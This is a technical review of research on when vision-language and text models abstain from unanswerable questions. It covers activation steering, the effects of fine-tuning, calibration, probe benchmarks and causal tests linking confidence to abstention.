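1. They ran each model on up to 5,000 separate training questions with no added instruction, and sorted the questions into those it refused and those it answered.
2. They recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of the input, before it had written anything. They matched the two groups by type of question.
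3. They subtracted the average activation for answered questions from the average for refused ones. The result, v, is a direction from answering towards refusing.
4. On new questions, they added a fixed amount of this direction to the activations at one layer, while the model read the end of the input and as it wrote each token.

If h is the original activation and α sets the strength, the new activation is

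h′ = h + α × v / ‖v‖

The added direction raised refusal in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. With no instruction in the prompt, refusal rose by 8.0, 4.4 and 5.2 points in the three models. Under two of the seven prompts, Suresh and colleagues also tested a random direction and one built from shuffled labels. The real direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than either.

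An instruction can increase refusal in these models, but so can a direction found in their activations on unprompted questions. One fixed direction per model works across differently worded prompts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar control in two small text-only models, with directions for unclear questions, missing knowledge and requests that conflict with human values.

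It is less clear whether the direction tracks missing evidence or only how ready the model is to refuse. None of the steered models refused any of 704 requests to describe or summarize an image, so the direction didn't make them refuse everything. But this test was easy, because a request to list visible objects gives a model little reason to refuse. A better test would compare similar questions that do and don't have an answer in the picture, and the experiment had no such pairs.

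In language models like these, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so an instruction placed after the question can't change how the model has already processed the image and the question. The evidence-aware instruction still raised refusal by 19.4 to 45.2 points when placed there. If some of that increase was selective, the information behind it must have been present in what the model had already processed. But the model might have compared the question with the picture only after reading the instruction, so the result doesn't fully establish whether the signal had been suppressed or had not yet been computed.

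### Training changes how models respond

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model's training. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the three models with 10,000 examples, using supervised training and three preference methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), ORPO and SimPO. ORPO combines supervised and preference training in one objective, while SimPO doesn't require the reference copy of the model that DPO uses. Each cell of the table gives the refusal rate with no instruction, followed by the rate with the evidence-aware instruction before the question.

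| Added training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9%, 40.9% | 26.6%, 65.4% | 34.7%, 65.0% |
| Supervised | 87.7%, 99.7% | 90.3%, 98.3% | 94.9%, 99.9% |
| DPO | 40.4%, 75.1% | 31.1%, 70.4% | 88.7%, 92.8% |
| ORPO | 83.9%, 99.1% | 87.3%, 96.7% | 94.2%, 99.6% |
| SimPO | 20.0%, 48.2% | 27.7%, 68.2% | 38.9%, 69.8% |

After supervised training or ORPO, the models refused more often with no instruction than the original models did with any of the instructions. Where training had less effect, as with SimPO, the instruction still added about 30 points or more. Training and instructions can therefore partly replace each other in setting the policy.

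However, the trained models had learned to use the language of refusal without always withholding the answer. After supervised training, up to 30.8% of InternVL3-2B's replies combined a refusal with a real attempt to answer, and after ORPO up to 33.2% did. In the original model, at most 1.8% did under the same two prompts. Such a reply might state that the image doesn't show the date and then name one anyway.

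Post-training may also make a model's uncertainty more sensitive to wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the text-only Llama 2 7B base model with its chat version on trivia questions, each asked in several paraphrases. They measured prompt sensitivity as the share of the total variation in answers that came from differences between wordings rather than from repeated answers to the same wording.

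This share would be about 16.7% in a model that responded only to meaning, given six answers to each of two wordings. On one set of trivia questions, the share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. On another set, it was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model.

Cox and colleagues then used the variation in the answers to predict which answers were correct. With 12 answers to a single wording, the AUROC on the first set was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. Spreading the 12 answers over six wordings raised the base model's AUROC only slightly, to 0.881, but raised the chat model's to 0.836. Some of the prompt sensitivity in assistants may therefore come from post-training. But the experiment tested one small model from 2023 and varied the wording of questions, not an instruction to abstain.

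The logic-puzzle study compared training stages more directly, using three text-only versions of Olmo-3-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. The researchers used a logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. They measured how much the log-probability of "Unknown" rose when the prompt included it as an option. Averaged over the network's last layers (26 to 33), the rise was 4.7 for the base model, 13.9 after instruction tuning and 0.63 after reinforcement learning alone.

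If these are natural logarithms, the probability rose about 110-fold in the base model, about a millionfold after instruction tuning, and less than twofold after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to instruction tuning. The small rise after reinforcement learning is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that rewarding only correct answers can remove abstention.

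However, a large rise does not always change the reply. If the probability of "Unknown" goes from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred, that is a rise of 13.8, but the model will still almost never output it. The base model's rise is also hard to interpret, because mentioning almost any word as an option makes a language model more likely to produce it.

The same study counted actual replies from Gemma 4, another family of models, in base and instruction-tuned versions at four sizes. At the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning clearly increased how often the models chose "Unknown" on puzzles with a definite answer. At the two larger sizes, the gap nearly disappeared, partly because larger base models chose "Unknown" more often. On these text puzzles, large base models therefore reacted to the extra option about as much as instruction-tuned ones did.

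## Whether multimodal models carry usable uncertainty before instruction tuning

The most direct test of the pretraining view for images is to measure the same multimodal model before and after instruction tuning. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with three pairs of models, all from 2023 and now mainly of historical interest.

Two of the pairs were versions of LLaVA-1.5, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LLaVA's first training stage adjusts only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model, and its second stage, instruction tuning, also changes the language model. The third pair was Qwen-VL and its assistant version, Qwen-VL-Chat.

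### Seven tests, before and after

Chen and colleagues gave the models questions about images and measured the models' confidence by the probabilities they assigned to the answers. MMBench and SEED-Bench cover a wide range of visual skills, MathVerse contains maths problems with diagrams, Creature covers the habits of living things, and ScreenShot uses stills from films. Each cell below gives the figure before instruction tuning, then after.

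| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | LLaVA 7B | 0.542, 0.741 | 0.448, 0.757 | 0.118, 0.075 |
| | LLaVA 13B | 0.636, 0.741 | 0.423, 0.836 | 0.235, 0.101 |
| | Qwen-VL | 0.742, 0.762 | 0.604, 0.755 | 0.137, 0.079 |
| SEED-Bench | LLaVA 7B | 0.363, 0.636 | 0.360, 0.645 | 0.075, 0.105 |
| | LLaVA 13B | 0.432, 0.636 | 0.351, 0.776 | 0.101, 0.139 |
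| | Qwen-VL | 0.504, 0.613 | 0.482, 0.632 | 0.072, 0.071 |
| BilbaoQA2 | LLaVA 7B | 0.412, 0.606 | 0.357, 0.686 | 0.058, 0.081 |
| | LLaVA 13B | 0.577, 0.741 | 0.369, 0.826 | 0.207, 0.096 |
| | Qwen-VL | 0.564, 0.683 | 0.544, 0.601 | 0.113, 0.145 |
| RealworldQA | LLaVA 7B | 0.390, 0.480 | 0.309, 0.532 | 0.086, 0.058 |
| | LLaVA 13B | 0.350, 0.540 | 0.264, 0.671 | 0.091, 0.131 |
| | Qwen-VL | 0.450, 0.540 | 0.413, 0.579 | 0.063, 0.068 |
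| MathVerse | LLaVA 7B | 0.238, 0.215 | 0.235, 0.414 | 0.059, 0.202 |
| | LLaVA 13B | 0.288, 0.258 | 0.182, 0.474 | 0.106, 0.197 |
| | Qwen-VL | 0.232, 0.314 | 0.285, 0.453 | 0.055, 0.146 |
| Creature | LLaVA 7B | 0.635, 0.770 | 0.497, 0.747 | 0.162, 0.092 |
| | LLaVA 13B | 0.530, 0.860 | 0.379, 0.853 | 0.157, 0.040 |
| | Qwen-VL | 0.770, 0.740 | 0.620, 0.893 | 0.173, 0.158 |
| ScreenShot | LLaVA 7B | 0.600, 0.790 | 0.454, 0.795 | 0.145, 0.061 |
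| | LLaVA 13B | 0.640, 0.800 | 0.386, 0.877 | 0.275, 0.077 |
| | Qwen-VL | 0.611, 0.788 | 0.750, 0.810 | 0.179, 0.062 |

Calibration error fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in the other 9. Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in calibration may not be directly tied to fine-tuning, and offer this as reassurance that tuning does little harm.

The last column supports that reading, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The confidence column shows a much more regular pattern, with average confidence rising in all 21 comparisons. It was below accuracy in 19 of them before tuning and above accuracy in 17 afterwards, so tuning usually turned underconfident models into overconfident ones. Whether ECE rose or fell depended mostly on how much accuracy rose at the same time.

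On MathVerse's maths problems, both LLaVA models became slightly less accurate and Qwen-VL improved by only eight points, but all three became far more confident, so their calibration errors rose. This is a bad sign for abstention, because low confidence matters most on questions a model can't answer.

### Why low confidence isn't the same as caution

Even before its own instruction tuning, LLaVA contains a language model that has been instruction-tuned, because its first training stage keeps Vicuna's weights frozen. The models' lower confidence before tuning is therefore not clear evidence for the pretraining view.

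Chen and colleagues found that Vicuna 7B was overconfident on MMLU, a text-only exam, with 38% accuracy and 59% confidence. The same weights became underconfident when answering questions about images through a newly trained connecting module, probably because the language model couldn't yet interpret the module's output well.

Another of their experiments supports this. It compared the models' confidence when given images with their confidence when given accurate written descriptions instead. After the first stage, the LLaVA models were much more confident with the descriptions, but after the second stage the difference was small. If a model is unsure about every picture, sharp or blurred, its confidence doesn't indicate which ones are unclear.

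Qwen-VL is the better case because its text-only counterpart in the paper is Qwen-7B, which is not a chat model. Before instruction tuning, Qwen-VL's average confidence was within four percentage points of its accuracy on SEED-Bench, BilbaoQA2 and RealworldQA. This is decent evidence that a multimodal model can have sensible confidence before instruction tuning, but it isn't decisive, because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others can cancel in an average. This evidently happened on BilbaoQA2, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.113 even though average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.02.

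Chen and colleagues also added noise to pictures of organisms, and confidence fell as the noise increased. Confidence rose again when they added sentences describing the organism. Abstention depends on this kind of signal, but they don't break the result down by training stage.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Before tuning, LLaVA 7B had low calibration error on MathVerse, but its accuracy and confidence were both about 24%, close to chance with four options, so the low error doesn't show that its confidence was a usable signal. A more useful check is whether confidence is higher on the questions a model answers correctly.

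*Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues, 2024) measured how usable models' uncertainty is on VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people who had questions about them. Many of the photographs are blurred or miss the object in question, so the test is closer than most to the problem of deciding when to abstain. One of the models was Flamingo 3B, an early multimodal model from before instruction tuning became common, which received four worked examples in the prompt.

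Flamingo answered 71.7% of the questions and got only 20.5% of those answers right. But the probability it gave to its answers separated the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Of the 12.1% of answers it was most confident in, 70% were right. On *UNK-VQA*, whose questions are harder to recognise as unanswerable, the AUROC was 0.724.

This is the best evidence here that models have an uncertainty signal before instruction tuning. A model can evidently read photographs poorly and still assign much lower probabilities to its bad guesses.

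The same test gave the instruction-tuned LLaVA 13B an AUROC of only 0.688. AUROC covers only the questions a model answers, and LLaVA answered just 34% of them, getting 61% of those right. It declined the rest, presumably including many of the hopeless photographs, so its score left out many easy-to-spot failures that Flamingo's included. The lower score therefore doesn't show that tuning damaged the signal.

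As in the semantic calibration experiments, the prompt contained worked examples and the researchers computed the confidence score themselves, so the result doesn't show that Flamingo could have used its signal when instructed to.

### Asking early models to abstain

*Beyond Task Performance* (Shukor, Rame and colleagues, 2023) tested abstention directly in ten versions of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open model families modelled on Flamingo. The versions had 3 to 80 billion parameters, and only some had been instruction-tuned. About 22% of the questions in the dataset had nothing to do with the image, and the correct reply to these was the keyword "doesnotapply".

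The models had low F1 scores for abstention when the prompt contained no image examples. IDEFICS did significantly better after instruction tuning, and all the models improved as Shukor and colleagues added worked examples. Even the best model, the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS, scored low.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that pretraining doesn't supply the ability, because the main tests contained no explicit instruction to abstain. The "zero-shot" prompt consisted of two examples without images, followed by the question. Unless one of those examples contained "doesnotapply", nothing in the prompt indicated that a model should answer with that keyword. The worked examples that helped so much also supplied the keyword. Shukor and colleagues report that adding an explicit instruction brought further gains, which suggests that part of the problem was that the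 prompt hadn't specified the expected answer.

The gain from instruction tuning is hard to interpret too. For the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS, developers trained about 2 billion parameters to make the base model, then all 9 billion during instruction tuning, so the improvement could come from the instructions or from letting the language model adapt to images for the first time.

*UNK-VQA* provides a second comparison. It takes examples from an ordinary visual question set and alters them by swapping words, negating the question, replacing the image, or masking or covering the relevant object. The table shows zero-shot accuracy when the model had to judge whether a question was answerable, choose among four options that included "unanswerable", or reply to the question.

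| Model | Instruction-tuned on images | Answerable or not | Four options | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 7B | no | 31.5% | 26.5% | 2.3% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | yes | 44.0% | 22.4% | 10.9% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | yes | 54.8% | 18.4% | 12.4% |

InstructBLIP seems clearly better at judging answerability, but two of these models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model can do that by giving neither of the permitted replies. The paper reports that such invalid replies made up 10.4% of the zero-shot output of Otter, an instruction-tuned relative of OpenFlamingo.

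Even InstructBLIP's 54.8% may mean very little, because a model could probably score about the same by labelling every question unanswerable. An older system in the same paper scored exactly 45.17% on this judgement with two different abstention methods, which suggests that it labelled every question answerable. If so, labelling every question unanswerable would score 54.83%.

OpenFlamingo's results with worked examples raise the same suspicion. Its accuracy on free replies rose from 2.3% with no examples to 45.3% with one, 54.8% with three and 54.6% with five. The model may have needed only to see how to abstain, but it could also have learned to write "unanswerable" every time. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show which explanation is right.

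Instruction-tuned models of the same period were not reliable either. Chen and colleagues identified the questions that LLaVA 7B could answer correctly ten times out of ten. On the remaining questions, the model never admitted ignorance unless the prompt encouraged it to. With that encouragement, it was selective on MMBench, declining 27% of the questions it didn't reliably know and 7% of those it did, but barely selective on a set of pathology images, where it declined 59% and 48%.

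*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7B LLaVA model abstained on 96.7% of unanswerable questions and 97.2% of answerable ones. The prompt told the model to write an option number, or 5 if its answer was uncertain, but the prompt listed no options, so 5 was the only number it gave. When the prompt listed four options, LLaVA abstained on at most 4% of the unanswerable questions in any category.

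Failures like these weaken the case against pretraining as the source of abstention. If tuned models from 2023 couldn't abstain sensibly under such prompts, untuned models' failure to do so doesn't show that they lacked the information needed to abstain.

### The language model, the encoder or the image-text stage

If pretraining supplies a signal, it could come from any of these three parts. Changing the language model can make a large difference. *UNK-VQA* includes two versions of LLaVA-1.6, one built on Vicuna 13B and the other on the smaller but newer Mistral 7B. Before any training on the dataset, accuracy on free replies was 21.5% with Vicuna and 49.3% with Mistral.

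The paper takes this as a sign of how much the language model matters. That seems right, but the two language models differ in their later training as well as their pretraining. Much of the gap could also come from one model being more likely to write "unanswerable". When the same two models only had to judge whether a question was answerable, the gap was much smaller (48.2% versus 57.0%).

Eisenschlos and colleagues offer some evidence that images themselves affect how well a model's probabilities track correctness. When they gave text-only models human-written captions in place of the photographs, the probability of an answer predicted its correctness less well than agreement among repeated answers did. For Flamingo, probability was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.767 for agreement. They speculate that images are noisier and less dense in information than text,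 so training on them forces a model to spread probability across more answers.

Image-text training could explain the difference from the text-only models, but so could many other factors, because the text-only models were PaLM 2 and Falcon and the experiment included no multimodal version of either. BLIP-2, another multimodal model, behaved like the text-only ones.

The encoder's training could also matter. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, describe a 3-billion-parameter model from Google whose image-text stage trains every part, including the encoder. They found that training the encoder, rather than keeping it fixed as LLaVA does, made no difference to the model's scores after fine-tuning on later tasks, but clearly improved its predictions during pretraining on tasks that depend on spatial detail. The encoder was therefore passing on more of what was in the picture,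 but they didn't test whether that included information about image quality.

Each pretraining prompt normally began with a label that identified the task. When Beyer and colleagues removed these labels, the model's predictions became noticeably less certain, but only where the rest of the prompt left the task ambiguous. So a multimodal model's probabilities can reflect ambiguity before any instruction tuning, at least when the ambiguity is in the text.

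### When noise makes models answer more

A signal that responds to image quality doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. *MoHoBench*, by Zhu, Duan and colleagues, is the benchmark of unanswerable visual questions from which Suresh and colleagues later drew their 900. The full set has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. Across 28 models, the average refusal rate was 21.3%. The rate is low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

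The correlation between parameter count and refusal rate was 0.46, so size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Llama 3.2 90B had the highest refusal rate, at 55.3% of the questions, while QVQ-72B, which is not much smaller, refused 7.4%. Llama's refusals also scored lowest for giving sensible reasons, so its high rate may come more from a general tendency to refuse than from detecting what the image lacked.

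In the more relevant experiment, the researchers added one of two kinds of random noise to the images for 1,000 of the questions and tested five models. Refusals fell in every case, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although they should have stayed the same or risen, since a noisy picture contains even less evidence. Changing the contrast had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that a model can still pick out fragments of a noisy picture, and that these give it a false impression of understanding.

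The experiment supports their conclusion that honesty in these models doesn't depend only on the language model, because the words of the question never changed. It's much less clear that the image side supplies a *useful* signal. Chen and colleagues found that noise lowers a model's confidence, while in this experiment noise made models more likely to answer. Both can be true if the internal signal and the decision to refuse are only loosely connected. The models in the noise experiment were finished assistants with no instruction to abstain, so the result is better evidence about their default policy than about what pretraining gave them.

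### What a "base" model has already practised

The obvious remedy is to test real multimodal base models, but that label covers a wide range of models. Beyer and colleagues call PaliGemma a base model "without instruction tuning". Its language model is the raw pretrained version of Gemma 2B, which makes it a much cleaner case than LLaVA in that respect.

Its image-text pretraining, however, used a billion examples and included a large amount of question answering. Programs generated questions about captioned pictures in 35 languages, with answers in English. Other questions were about which objects were in an image, how many there were, or whether a particular object was present. Answering this last kind is close to practice at spotting a false premise, because a model that has learned to answer "no" when asked if there's a dog in the picture has some of what it needs to decline a question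 about the dog's colour.

PaliGemma could not have learned an assistant's behavior from the output of a larger commercial multimodal model during pretraining, because none of its pretraining tasks used such output. Qwen3-VL might have learned such behavior from its pretraining captions, which a fine-tuned model rewrote.

PaliGemma also comes in a "mix" version, which Google fine-tuned on several tasks at once, including long answers to questions. Beyer and colleagues write that this fine-tuning "is not instruction tuning" but "a step in that direction". Google DeepMind's *PaliGemma 2* also comes in pretrained and fine-tuned versions, with 3, 10 or 28 billion parameters. Anyone who tests a fine-tuned version and reports that "PaliGemma" can or can't abstain has not tested a base model.

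Developers designed the pretrained version for further training rather than direct use, so it may not follow an instruction to reply "unknown" even if its probabilities show that it can't make out the picture.

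## Whether an internal signal becomes abstention without further help

A multimodal model can contain the information that a picture is insufficient and still answer the question. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured this gap in 11 models by asking the same questions in two ways. When the prompt contained only the question, the eight open-weight models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and the three closed commercial models on 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the picture was enough to answer the question, the open-weight models correctly answered no for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions, and the commercial models for 94.9%.

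The comparison is only useful if the models have to look at the picture to recognise an unanswerable question, which some older benchmarks don't require.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Researchers who look for an uncertainty signal often train a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probe can succeed by detecting a superficial difference between the two kinds of question instead of uncertainty. To check for this, He and Chen trained probes on a model's activations when it saw only the question or only the image. Neither input alone should be enough for the probe to succeed, because whether a picture answers a question depends on both.

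The table shows how often these probes were right. The last column, calculated from the number of questions of each kind, shows the score for always giving the more common label.

| Benchmark | Question only | Image only | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% | about 53% |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% | about 51% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% | about 54% |
| VAD-R (new) | 48.2% | 47.6% | 50% |

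MM-UPD makes many of its questions unanswerable by removing the right option or using standard templates, which leaves traces in the text. On the questions with a missing option, the text-only probe was right 99.8% of the time. TUBench's table questions have traces in the image instead, because TUBench blanks out cells to make them unanswerable. On these questions, a probe that saw only the image was right 99.7% of the time.

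A probe that detects a missing option or a blank cell does not measure uncertainty. Some of the success of Zhang's first-token probe may have come from such cues, because his unanswerable questions were of the same three kinds as MM-UPD's.

He and Chen built their own benchmark, VAD-R, to remove the cues:

1. A large Qwen model wrote questions about unedited photographs, and a first round of filtering left 30,386 of them.
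2. They trained a probe on the question text alone and kept the 8,357 questions whose answerability it predicted worst.
3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 unanswerable candidates against the photographs. Only 926 passed, and the researchers matched these with 926 answerable questions.

A person then checked 100 of the test questions and found 93 correctly annotated, 6 wrong and 1 borderline. About half of the unanswerable questions ask about something too small or too low in resolution to make out, and 44% ask about something hidden from view (a question can have several labels). These questions are closer to the problem of unclear images than multiple-choice questions with a missing option are.

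### Asked to answer, or asked to judge

The test set has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. The judging prompt asked whether a viewer could "reliably answer the question" from the image alone and allowed only "yes" or "no". The table gives the percentage of questions that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Unanswerable, answering | Unanswerable, judging | Answerable, answering | Answerable, judging |
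|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7 | 49.7 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 100.0 | 74.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 74.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 76.8 |
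| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 90.1 |

With the judging prompt, average recall on answerable questions fell from 100.0% to 77.2% for the open models and from 98.0% to 68.4% for the closed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified nearly all the unanswerable questions but also rejected more than three in five of the answerable ones. Overall accuracy still rose, from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones, so most of the models were distinguishing between the two kinds of question and not just rejecting more questions overall.

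Qwen3.6-27B's score is somewhat suspect because the same model decided which unanswerable questions to keep, so the benchmark contains only those it had already recognised as unanswerable. It also judged whether each model's direct reply counted as abstaining. However, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4 mini were not used to choose the questions, and they did well on both kinds.

Neither prompt matches the one Wang and Nalisnick used, which let a model either classify the image or return "unknown". The plain question gives less help because it doesn't mention abstaining, while the judging prompt gives more because the model doesn't have to answer the original question. The 11.4% and 16.3% therefore measure these models' default behavior and don't show what an instruction to abstain would have achieved.

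The default also depends on the type of question. When answering directly, no model abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions, although GPT-5.4 mini classified all of them as unanswerable. The four Qwen models abstained on 67% to 71% of the unanswerable location questions without being prompted to, but there were only 24 such questions, so these percentages are rough. The difference may arise because "how many" invites a number however poor the view is, while asking where something is makes its absence more obvious.

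### The same signal under both prompts

He and Chen then looked for the signal inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They recorded the activations h at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, for 1,226 training questions. Subtracting the average for unanswerable questions from the average for answerable ones gave a direction, which they scaled to length 1 and called d. They scored each new question by its position along that direction:

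z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here c is the midpoint between the two averages and σ is the spread of the scores on the training questions. A positive z puts a question on the answerable side.

They found one direction for each prompt and tested both on 326 other questions. At layer 31, scoring the judging prompt's activations along the judging direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 91.95%. Scoring the plain question's activations along the same direction gave 90.01%. In the 7B version, at layer 22, the figures were 94.51% and 93.98%.

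In these two models, on these questions, the signal was present even when the prompt mentioned neither evidence nor abstaining. The activation experiment on MoHoBench questions had left open whether an instruction causes the model to compute the signal or only to act on one it already has.

The judging prompt changed the activations a great deal, but mostly not along the answerability direction. At the 3B model's last layer, it moved the average activation by 10.3 units along that direction and by 91.1 units at right angles to it. He and Chen suggest that the larger movement comes partly from the change of task, from answering a question to assessing it. The extra words in the prompt could also contribute. Either way, the result fits the idea that an instruction mainly changes what a model does with information it already has.

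### Why the signal doesn't reach the answer

He and Chen suggest that instruction tuning and preference training reinforce helpful, substantive replies, so the model tends to answer regardless of what its activations contain. This is plausible, and the text-only experiments in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* show that rewarding only correct answers can have this effect. But He and Chen didn't compare models before and after post-training, so they haven't tested this explanation. Pretraining could also contribute to the habit if its question-answer pairs nearly always have definite answers.

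Their attempts to fix the problem give some idea of where it lies. In one, they fine-tuned the 3B model to choose between answering and abstaining, and added a penalty that pulled its internal score for the plain question towards its score under the judging prompt. The model correctly answered or abstained on 77.3% of questions with the penalty and 76.7% without it. Adjusting the signal hardly helped, perhaps because the signal was already good.

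Their main method, Rep2Act, trains the model to decide whether a question is answerable before replying. The model first writes a token meaning "answerable" or "unanswerable", then a rationale and reply that fit it. One part of the training raises the correct token's score relative to the other's, and another penalises replies that contradict the chosen token. Correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% in the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% in the 7B model. The training used 1,226 VAD-R questions and 3,406 from other sources.

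Results on other benchmarks suggest that the signal is narrower than a general measure of answerability. Rep2Act's internal score had an AUROC of 93.0% on VAD-R with the 3B model, but only 57.2% on TUBench and 57.7% on UNK-VQA, where 50% is chance. A simpler probe on the scores for the first output token fell from 90.7% on VAD-R to 57.1% on TUBench and 55.6% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen say their method generalizes effectively, which overstates these results. Their evidence is stronger with TUBench's own prompts, where F1 for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 29.6% to 53.3% and accuracy from 59.2% to 64.9%.

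A direction learned from objects that are hidden or too small may not apply to a blank table cell or an altered question. If so, a model could have several signals for different kinds of missing evidence, and a probe trained on one kind would miss the others.

### Changing abstention through selected features

The feature-steering experiments in *Dr. No* also suggest that there are several signals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many directions called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers can strengthen or weaken them while the model runs.

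The main model was LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which is instruction-tuned. To find features related to abstention, the researchers gave it 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" among the options. They made the unanswerable questions by pairing a question with the wrong picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the right answer. They kept only the questions the model handled correctly, then ranked the features by how much more active they were when the model abstained than when it answered.

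At layer 24, a single feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. But the model was about to choose "Unanswerable" on every question in one group, so the feature could represent that decision, the evidence behind it, or both.

The researchers then added a combination of features to the activations while the model read the prompt:

h′ = h + g × α × (v_A − v_C)

Here v_A combines three features associated with abstaining, and v_C combines three associated with answering. The strength α is fixed, while g ranges from 0 to 1 and increases as the abstention features become more active on the current question. The intervention therefore mostly amplifies a signal that is already present.

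On UNK-VQA, correct abstention rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Randomly chosen features gave 35.6, so the choice of features mattered. But applying the same method to ordinary activations, without the autoencoder, gave 38.2. The sparse features are useful for studying the model but seem to add little to controlling abstention on this benchmark.

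MM-UPD pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one, and its main score counts a pair only if the model handles both correctly. The table compares steering with a simple alternative that rejects any answer whose log-probability is below a threshold.

| Reason the question is unanswerable | No change | Feature steering | Log-probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
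| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Steering helped with all three, but the threshold did better on average, at 48.1% compared with 44.4%. The difference was largest when the right option was missing. In those cases the picture fits the question, so features that respond to a mismatch between them may not help, but the model's output probabilities can still show that none of the options is good.

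Results on text were similarly mixed. The researchers selected features in Qwen3.5-2B using the maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, and steering with them raised the harmonic mean on other maths questions from 71.1 to 77.6. Steering didn't improve on the unsteered model for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. *Dr. No* concludes that no single universal signal controls abstention. The experiments support this for the features and models tested, but the selection method could have missed features that carry a signal common to all these cases.

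### Confidence as a cause of abstention

A model may have an uncertainty signal and abstain at the right times without the signal causing the abstention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this causal link in text-only experiments on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

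The models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after calibrating it on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

This is a zero-shot test, and the confidence scores came from a prompt that didn't mention abstaining, much as Wang and Nalisnick's captions did. The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

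P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Difficulty was GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Suppose, ignoring difficulty, that β₀ is 6 and β₁ is −10. The model would then abstain 88% of the time at 40% confidence, 50% of the time at 60%, and 12% of the time at 80%. Its implicit threshold would be 60%.

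Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the alternatives, which included the question's topic and wording and how easily a search could find relevant text. The models were therefore probably not just reacting to questions that looked hard. However, the researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the same instruction evidently doesn't make every tuned model abstain often.

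To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. Adding the resulting direction made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. Because all 50 answers were correct, the direction can't simply represent correctness.

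One weakness of the method is that the researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best real option and the probability of the abstention option. The direction therefore also separated questions on which Gemma was close to abstaining from those on which it wasn't, and it would be surprising if such a direction had no effect on abstention. A second analysis found that steering worked mainly by moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and much less by changing the rule that turns probabilities into a choice. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so moving probability to the abstention option is almost by definition making it abstain.

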